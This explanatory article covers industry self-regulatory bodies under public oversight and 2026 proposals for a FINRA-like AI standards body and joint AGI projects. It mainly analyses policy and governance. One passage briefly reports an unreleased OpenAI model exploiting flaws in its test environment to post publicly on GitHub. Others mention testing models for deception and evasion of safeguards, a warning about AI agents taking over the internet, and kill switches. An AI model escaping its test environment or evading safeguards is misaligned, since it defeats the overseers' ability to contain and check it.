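# Industry consortia under public oversight for developing high-stakes technologies

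## What an industry consortium under public oversight is

An industry consortium is a body that competing firms jointly create, fund and govern for a shared purpose. It is under public oversight when a public authority can approve, inspect, overrule or replace what it does. Most interest in such bodies concerns technologies whose failures reach well beyond the firm responsible: nuclear reactors, aircraft, the financial system and, lately, advanced AI. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete to build the most capable AI models, were exploring a joint body modelled on the organization that polices American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

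In a research consortium, members carry out research or development together and share the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, supporters like this arrangement because it spreads costs and risks and lets firms attempt work too expensive for any one of them. To help separate joint research from collusion, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, the main US statute on the subject, excludes from its definition of a "joint venture" any exchange of price or sales information that the venture does not reasonably need.

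A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-funded body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes breaches. Despite the name, the industry often does not regulate itself alone. IOSCO's *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000) describes the typical form as a combination of private interests and government oversight. The paper was presented to IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, with the stated aim of advocating self-regulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives a stricter definition in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994). In "audited self-regulation", Congress or an agency gives a private organization the power to implement and enforce public law, and the agency keeps the power to act on its own and to review what the organization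 does.

That is delegation, in which a public authority hands one of its own tasks, such as inspection or certification, to a private body or firm. Delegation does not require a consortium, since an agency can let a single manufacturer certify its own products or rely on an independent laboratory's findings. The legal scholar McAllister lists three ways government can use private regulation: it can write private standards into law, endorse an industry's self-regulation, or rely on third parties to verify compliance. Of these, only endorsing self-regulation requires an organization that competitors run together.

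### Neighbouring institutions

| Institution | Who governs it | Who pays | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Member firms | Members | Very little |
| Voluntary SRO | Member firms, sometimes with outside directors | Members | Expulsion and bad publicity |
| SRO under public oversight | Member firms and outside directors, within limits set by an agency | Members | Fines, suspension and, if membership is compulsory, loss of the right to trade |
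| Ordinary regulator | Public officials | Taxpayers, or firms through levies | Fines, lawsuits, loss of a licence |
| Nationalized project | The state | Taxpayers | Loss of a contract, if it has one |

A trade association represents its industry but has no real power over a member that disagrees. An ordinary regulator may listen to firms but doesn't give them a vote. In a nationalized project, the state owns and directs the work, and companies take part only as contractors, if at all.

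Institutions can move from one row to another. In 1936 American securities dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges formed a voluntary national organization. Two years later Congress created a legal status for such associations, and the organization eventually developed into today's regulator of brokers. Some designs also fall between two rows. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced AI models in a public-private partnership, an arrangement between a research consortium and a nationalized laboratory.

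### Three jobs

Firms can develop a technology together, as American chip makers did in Sematech, a research consortium they founded in 1987 with federal support. They can set and enforce rules, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American brokers. Or they can share safety information, as the large AI developers do through the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body. Every major developer except xAI has joined the Forum, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

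One organization can do more than one of these jobs, but the jobs conflict. Policing can reduce information sharing, because a firm that expects a fine for every failure it reports will report fewer. The Congressional Research Service records a different objection to joint development, that cooperation dampens the competition innovation needs. That is a drawback for an ordinary product. For a dangerous one, slower competition may be partly what the designers want, but it matters whether they slow the risky work or only their rivals.

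### The levers of public oversight

"Oversight" can mean many things, so it helps to look at what powers an authority has. American securities law is unusually explicit about these. Except where another source is cited, the provisions below come from the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, which sets out the powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

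- Approving rules. An SRO must file every proposed rule change. The SEC publishes it, takes comments and normally has 45 days to approve it or begin proceedings against it. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.
- Appointing board members. The section gives the SEC no power to appoint directors, though it can remove one who wilfully breaks the rules or fails without excuse to enforce them. The SEC also shapes boards indirectly: Thomas reports that it requires a majority of directors from outside the industry.
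- Auditing. The agency examines how the SRO does its work, as well as what it decides. ACUS treats this as a condition of the whole arrangement and asks for enough money, expertise and knowledge of the SRO's internal controls to do it.
- Hearing appeals. A firm that the SRO punishes or refuses to admit has thirty days to ask for review, and the agency can open a review unasked. The penalty stays in force meanwhile unless the agency orders otherwise.
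- Compelling membership. US law requires brokers and dealers to belong to an SRO, as the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) explains.
- Overruling decisions. The SEC can cancel an excessive sanction, order the SRO to admit an applicant, and add to or delete from its rules. ACUS would also have the agency enforce those rules itself where necessary, so that a lenient SRO does not get the last word.
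- Withdrawing recognition. After a hearing, the SEC can suspend an SRO's registration for up to twelve months or revoke it.

Some of these powers are easier to use than others. If the SEC misses its deadlines on a rule change, the law treats the change as approved, so an understaffed agency ends up approving changes by default. Withdrawing an SRO's recognition is the most drastic power and possibly the least credible, because someone else would then have to do its work. In the 1930s, the SEC concluded that it could not practicably regulate off-exchange dealers directly.

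Much of the theory of supervised self-regulation depends on a credible threat that government will step in if the industry body fails. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, described this threat as a shotgun that government would keep behind the door, loaded and well oiled, in the hope of never using it, according to a 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The threat is less effective if everyone knows that government cannot carry it out.

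### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a particular person or body, called the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and they may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word can mean anything from openness to good behaviour, and it makes it possible to check whether someone is accountable.

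By this definition, an SRO under public oversight needs two kinds of accountability. Each member firm is accountable to the SRO for following its rules, and can be fined, suspended or expelled for breaking them. The SRO is accountable to the agency for writing adequate rules and enforcing them, and can lose its directors, rulebook or registration if it fails. The agency in turn is accountable to the legislature and the courts. A scheme can hold firms strictly accountable to the SRO while barely holding the SRO accountable to the agency, in which case the firms answer only to each other.

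Bovens's definition of accountability also excludes some things that companies often offer. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one, and inviting comments on a draft standard is consultation. But Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, so an agency that rarely punishes an SRO may still be holding it to account, although outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this from neglect.

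### The case for

The oldest argument for this model is that industry insiders know more than regulators. According to the SEC's release, Congress chose self-regulation for the securities industry because it thought direct federal regulation would be too expensive and the industry was too complex for outsiders. Thomas makes the same argument about AI, saying that the details of training and testing that a regulator needs are trade secrets or known only to employees, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. The law professor Kevin Frazier likewise argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks or judging the developers' safeguards.

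The lack of expertise that makes an agency want to delegate also makes it a poor supervisor. ACUS surveyed American programs of audited self-regulation and found that the effective ones typically had an organized and expert industry, clear rules that could be applied objectively, and an agency expert enough to audit the results. Every program that the government had ended or never put into effect lacked at least one of these. Checking someone's work usually takes less skill than doing it, and the case for delegating to experts depends on that difference being large. Nobody has shown how large it is for AI. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyzed five American proposals for governing the most advanced AI and found that four assumed a government with enough talent for technical work such as setting standards.

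Competition also discourages lengthy testing, because a company that tests for longer releases later and may lose customers and investors to a rival that tested less. Thomas gives the example of Anthropic, which said it dropped a safety commitment because the commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage.

It has to bind every competitor, though. Of about six thousand American securities dealers in the 1930s, only seventeen hundred joined the voluntary organization. The rest could free ride, benefiting from whatever respectability it earned for the trade without sharing the burden. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, finds the same problem in voluntary schemes for AI. An industry body has no authority over a provider that stays out, or over someone who modifies a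 freely downloadable model. Compulsory membership can bind providers within one country, but it does much less about people who modify models.

Another argument is that when one firm's accident damages the reputation of its whole industry, firms have a selfish reason to watch each other. The securities dealers organized in 1933 to repair their collective image after the 1929 crash, and American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* builds on this idea to propose that the financial industry itself be responsible for protecting the public from financial crises. But a shared reputation gives firms a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them, and which motive is stronger probably depends on how likely outsiders are to find out.

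### The case against

Any regulator or joint body risks capture, which means coming to serve the firms it supervises instead of the public. The risk is greater for an SRO because the firms it inspects also fund it and help run it. The SEC calls this conflict of interest inherent. Its large study of the securities markets in the early 1960s concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant supervision. In its 2004 release, the SEC nevertheless judged that the system had served investors well, though it was assessing a system it was part of. Thomas replies to the concern about capture that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least make some of that influence visible.

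Rivals who meet to agree on safety can also agree to favour themselves. The Buttonwood Agreement of 1792, from which the New York Stock Exchange grew, bound its signatories to favour one another when they bought and sold. A less obvious danger is a safety rule that only established firms can afford to follow. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns of locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents, and would let self-regulatory organisations share in regulating AI but never do all of it. Thomas thinks the risk is smaller in AI than among small brokers, because building a leading model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. That seems right for companies trying to build the largest models, but it is less reassuring for a competitor building a cheaper model that a badly drawn threshold happens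 to cover.

Penalties are also a weak point, because a voluntary body that punishes a member severely may lose that member. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours self-regulation, therefore proposes sanctions based on membership, certification and access to markets. But if expulsion would put a member out of business, the private body is exercising something very like state power, as the Cato Institute essay stresses. The essay argues that such a body wields public power without answering to the public if it is loosely supervised, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid and makes it a federal agency in all but name. The essay proposes leaving research and testing to competing private bodies and coercion to government.

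The remaining complaint is that SROs are opaque and unaccountable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) repeats this charge before arguing that an SRO may suit AI anyway. ACUS recommends giving the public the same access to an SRO's regulatory records that it would have if the SRO were an agency. This remedy is awkward to apply to AI because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) observes, a body that tests unreleased models will produce findings that bear on national security and will be a prime target for spies.

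### What could settle the argument

Economic models can show when firms would want to police each other, given assumptions about what they know and what they stand to lose. Laboratory experiments test some of those assumptions on real people, but with small stakes. Statistical studies compare members of an industry program with non-members, and histories of particular industries show what joint bodies did under pressure. The most direct evidence comes from joint bodies in AI itself, but it covers only a few years.

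Disasters are rare, which makes safety hard to measure. Suppose an industry sets up a joint body and then has no disaster for thirty years. Even if the true risk were 9.5 percent a year, a run that long would occur about one time in twenty. Researchers therefore use inspection scores, minor incidents or emissions instead, which may or may not correlate with the risk of catastrophe.

Comparing members with non-members is also difficult because firms choose whether to join. The program will look more effective than it is if careful firms join because they can comply easily, and less effective if careless firms join because they need the credential. Compulsory membership removes this problem but leaves no outsiders for comparison. Experimenters can assign membership at random, but they cannot stage a disaster such as a meltdown to test whether membership helps prevent one.

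Timing also makes the effect of these bodies hard to measure. Industries tend to found them just after a crisis, when legislators are passing new laws and frightened managers are already changing their practices. Some improvement would probably have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison probably overstates the new body's effect.

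## Proposals for a shared body to test and police AI developers

The proposals for AI also followed a scare. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, and the company had to disable it. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the model's return without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. That same month, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google modeled its framework on FINRA.

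### The Hassabis plan

The best-known proposal came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to create a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would work like this:

1. AI companies pay most of the cost, because the body needs first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. Independent technical experts and open-source developers sit on the board. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold the majority.
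2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "frontier", and so does the company that built it. Staff revise the benchmarks as models improve.
3. The body encourages frontier companies to publish technical details of their models, vet key employees and fund safety research.
4. Companies voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where the tests touch on national security.
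5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market. This covers foreign models and freely downloadable ones. Models below the thresholds are exempt.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

Hassabis says little about how the voluntary scheme would become mandatory. He gives no date and doesn't say who would decide that the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, objected that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, as well as independent audits of whether companies meet them. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports the objection and suggests that a voluntary start may be the only kind the Trump administration would accept, since it had repeatedly rejected licensing.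 Bengio concedes that a voluntary start is pragmatic. But companies would help write the early tests, and they would have little reason to speed up the change to mandatory rules that keep products off the market if they fail.

Kahn describes the review period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so a company that handed over its model the day before release would comply. A review tied to release can also miss models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models, given conflicting instructions about where to post a result, had spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in its test environment to post on the public site GitHub. A review in the last month before release could easily come too late to catch such behavior.

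Defining "frontier" by benchmarks covers small but unusually capable models that a size threshold would miss, but it also gives developers who want to avoid review a reason to make their models score badly. Hassabis instead expects developers to want the frontier label for its prestige. That is plausible while review is voluntary, but less so once the label means facing a test that can keep a model off the market. To deal with companies that tune their models to the tests, he would have the body eventually write its own tests and keep them secret.

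Hassabis mentions the slowdown in only part of a sentence in the essay. He doesn't say who would call it, what would trigger it, or what would happen to a company that refused.

### What became of the Treasury plan

Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* explains that Bessent was partly concerned about the safety of the systems banks use to move money. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for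 it or what the SEC's role would be.

No agency has more experience supervising self-regulatory organizations than the SEC, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. He would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

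By September the plan had apparently changed to a body that would report to a Treasury official (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Two weeks later he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

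In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Bessent is a member (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows FINRA well. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, predicted that Clayton would implicitly approve the six companies' forming a self-regulatory organization. The task force would offer voluntary guidance and consider later whether the government needs enforcement powers. If Nguyen is right, the industry will organize itself before the government decides whether to police it, and public enforcement may never follow.

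### Government power to block

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. In September Amodei called for slower development, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Blocking training would happen much earlier than the review Hassabis proposes, and can stop a dangerous model from being built. Amodei would also have companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

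A weaker version lets government test models but not block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a framework under which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot stop one, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The testing requirement therefore holds only when CAISI can keep up, and its director's resignation in July 2026, after about three months in the job, raises doubts about that. Supporters of an industry-funded body see this as a reason to prefer their model. The Washington Examiner piece argues that membership fees can pay for evaluators and equipment without a yearly vote in Congress.

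ARI (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead proposes that developers keep writing their own safety frameworks and that the federal government hold each one to minimum standards.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to every plan that relies on a federal agency. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss the head of any agency except the Federal Reserve. An official who can block a model could therefore come under pressure to block a disfavoured company's model or approve a friend's. Thomas agrees that agencies have lost their independence but thinks a private board can supply it, because the president can't fire its members. The president would still have some influence through the supervising agency, which could veto candidates for the board and edit the body's rules.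 Thomas relies on a list of permitted subjects and on the courts to limit this influence.

### Filling in the details

Thomas also specifies much of what Hassabis leaves open. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models reach. The agency, rather than the member companies, would adjust the threshold as technology changed, because companies that vote on the rules have an interest in who else must follow them.

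Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, as they do at FINRA. Members would elect the industry directors together, which would make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. A new independent director would need the votes of a majority of the industry directors and a majority of the sitting independent directors. Thomas wants directors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry directors reject anyone they expect to be strict.

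Thomas worries that such a body would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He proposes letting the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. Inspectors would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the agency.

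The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would give any single developer less control over the budget. A conflict of interest would remain, because Google both supplies computing power and builds frontier models.

Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model in the United States until it had passed testing. An American company that deployed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be responsible for testing it. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get a banned model, but he argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

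### Several private regulators

The Cato Institute essay proposes splitting the job among specialized private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Competition might produce better tests, and evaluators could check one another's work. The proposal is partly motivated by a constitutional concern that a private body's legality becomes more doubtful as its coercive power grows. WLF (2026), a paper from the Washington Legal Foundation, already makes that objection to FINRA.

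Other designs make joining voluntary but reward it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain. The more developers fear being sued, the more this protection will attract them. Some will look for the most lenient certifier if they can choose among several. The Cato Institute essay describes the same risk in its own plan, which relies on the federal minimum to limit the damage.

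| | Hassabis | Thomas | Cato Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly AI companies | Suppliers of computing power | Not specified |
| Who is covered | Developers whose models pass benchmark thresholds | Developers above a threshold of training computation, later of capability | Frontier developers, as CAISI defines them |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | Compulsory, including internal models | Testing before and after release |
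| Penalties | Exclusion from the US market, once review is mandatory | Extra testing or monitoring from the body; fines or suspension from the agency | Deadlines for repairs from private bodies; sanctions from an agency |
| Who can block a release | The standards body, once review is mandatory | The body, subject to appeal to the agency and then the courts | A federal agency, or a private body after agency review |

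### Agreements across borders and among companies

All of these bodies would be American, and a rule about the US market would not cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own army. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. Access to American models is a strong inducement only while those models are clearly better than the alternatives. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a more modest proposal in 2023 for an international consortium in which developers and outside evaluators would assess risks together.

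On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a treaty-like agreement among companies. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported. Unlike the Hassabis plan, this would specify what triggers a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within a week that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

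### Five design questions

In July 2026 three authors at the Council on Foreign Relations set out five questions that any FINRA for AI would have to answer. They think the model could work but that the proposals leave its most important features undecided. Two of the three, Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, had been senior AI officials at American agencies.

**Independence.** The authors compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public directors helps, but those directors can develop conflicts of interest too. The authors would therefore separate three functions and fund each differently. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions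 with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, perhaps pairing RAND, a research organization experienced in classified work, with a civil-liberties group.

Gadinis offers a precedent that is less strict about industry funding. Accountants' professional bodies founded an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the standard-setters became full-time employees of a separate foundation and gave up their ties to firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. This suggests that an industry can found a standard-setter and later give up control of it, though in accounting this took decades. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would exclude industry money from standard-setting altogether, but it doesn't specify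 who would pay instead.

**National security.** The paper proposes deciding in advance how to handle secret findings. A small group with security clearances would advise on the tests without writing them, and results would be divided into three tiers: public ratings, findings for the company alone, and classified details. Hassabis would involve national laboratories but doesn't discuss secrecy. The Cato Institute's plan might limit what a spy could learn from any one body, but it would give more organizations secrets to protect.

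**Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want legislation that gives civil society a voice. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. A defender of the Hassabis plan could reply that a technical body works better with a narrow task, and Hassabis himself writes that technologists alone should not settle the wider economic questions. But even a body with a narrow task would make political choices when deciding which risks to test for.

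**Access and talent.** Evaluators now see only what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. One proposal would put several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same contract, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Staff are harder to secure. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, and would have companies lend experts to the committees that draft rules. These experts would bring current knowledge, but they would later return to the companies they had helped to regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal includes rules on conflicts of interest and a career path for evaluators, so that they don't treat the job merely as a step toward working at an AI company.

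The science of testing frontier models is unsettled. Benchmarks soon become too easy, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. Hassabis would update the tests about every three months, which deals with stale benchmarks but not with a model that changes after it has passed. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and would openly label early evaluations as provisional. It may well be right about the science, but provisional results are a weak basis for keeping a product worth billions of dollars off the market. They also make Bengio's objection harder to answer, because review could stay voluntary for years if it becomes mandatory only when the tests have proved robust.

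## Proposals for developing advanced AI in one joint project

Inspecting companies' models does not stop the companies from racing to build them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a joint body that would set standards, the news agency AFP reported, but each company would presumably keep developing its own models. More radical proposals would have developers build the most capable models together, or replace them with a single developer. Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially any economically useful task a person can. The proposed projects are consortia in a looser sense than Sematech was, because governments would usually hold more power in them than the rival firms would.

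### Four designs

Belfield proposes an allied public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies that make AI models, chips and data centres. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a better model for it than CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that inspired many people's calls for a "CERN for AI", because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. The F-35 program has one lead contractor, subcontractors in several countries, and partner governments whose access depends partly on what they pay. Belfield admits that the program is notorious for running late and over budget.

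Belfield's proposed partnership would start with a pilot, in which members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one frontier model. If that went well, they would do the same with each new generation of chips, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. When the partnership upgraded, it would pass its old chips on to licensed firms. The proposal would not ban private companies from frontier training, but it might have much the same effect on those outside the partnership.

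Belfield considers giving each country a vote, weighting votes by financial contribution and requiring consensus, but thinks all three risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose firms are essential to making advanced chips, but less so once the chips are in American data centres, where Belfield would put them.

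In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that corporations develop AGI and that individuals, pension funds and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. In his illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders. The host government, probably the United States, could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively.

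Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Having several would be close to the present situation. If there were only one, the government could help it win by restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving antitrust enforcement so that it could buy those rivals.

He also argues that worldwide shareholding is fairer than an American national project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership today is 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is reasonable for profits if people would buy AGI shares in roughly the same pattern as they own other shares. It is much less informative about control, because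 one class C share would outvote 999 class A shares.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, would put governments in charge. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Non-members that accepted the limit would receive some of the profits and restricted access to the models, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

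The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 percent to later members, including companies, whose shares would carry no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

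If companies bought the entire 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that could carry votes, or about 67.5 percent, which is enough to win a two-thirds vote by itself. Only the requirement that five other founders agree would then restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the note omits that requirement.

The note also proposes physical checks on the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. Bostrom suggests a similar switch for his corporation. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only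 while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the system down. Both switches are mainly meant to deter the United States from seizing the project, though a government prepared to seize a data centre would presumably try to disable the switch first.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its consortium would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI. All countries could join, including China. Its scientists would work in an extremely secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, on systems with no connection to the internet. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and move on to stronger ones only after proving these safe. Everywhere else, cloud companies would have to refuse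 training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, that is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, so the limit would rule out even models that are now several years old.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) adds a lower threshold, above which a company would have to convince a regulator that its model was safe before building it. Miotti also describes a kill switch, an emergency procedure in which regulators who saw signs of danger would order the developer or its cloud provider to stop training or withdraw the model. They would practise this regularly, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule. With the United States and China both members, that rule could determine whether the consortium ever managed to start or stop a training run.

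| | Allied partnership | Open global investment | International project | Multinational AGI Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | AI companies and governments, in US data centres | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | AI companies under contract | The consortium's own scientists |
| Who owns the result | Not settled; the US has the greatest access | The company | The project, whose investors share the profits | Not specified; member states share the benefits |
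| How votes are allotted | No formal votes; the US consults, then decides | By share class | By equity, with 52% for the US | Not specified |
| Who can stop a training run | The US government | The company or its host government; possibly a group of countries with keys | The project; founders, through kill switches | The consortium and regulators |
| What happens to firms outside | They get older chips and build smaller models | They compete freely, or face restrictions if government backs one company | They need permission above 10²⁷ operations | They cannot train above 10²⁴ operations |

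### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought's proposed project borrows much of its structure from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts the organization's history.

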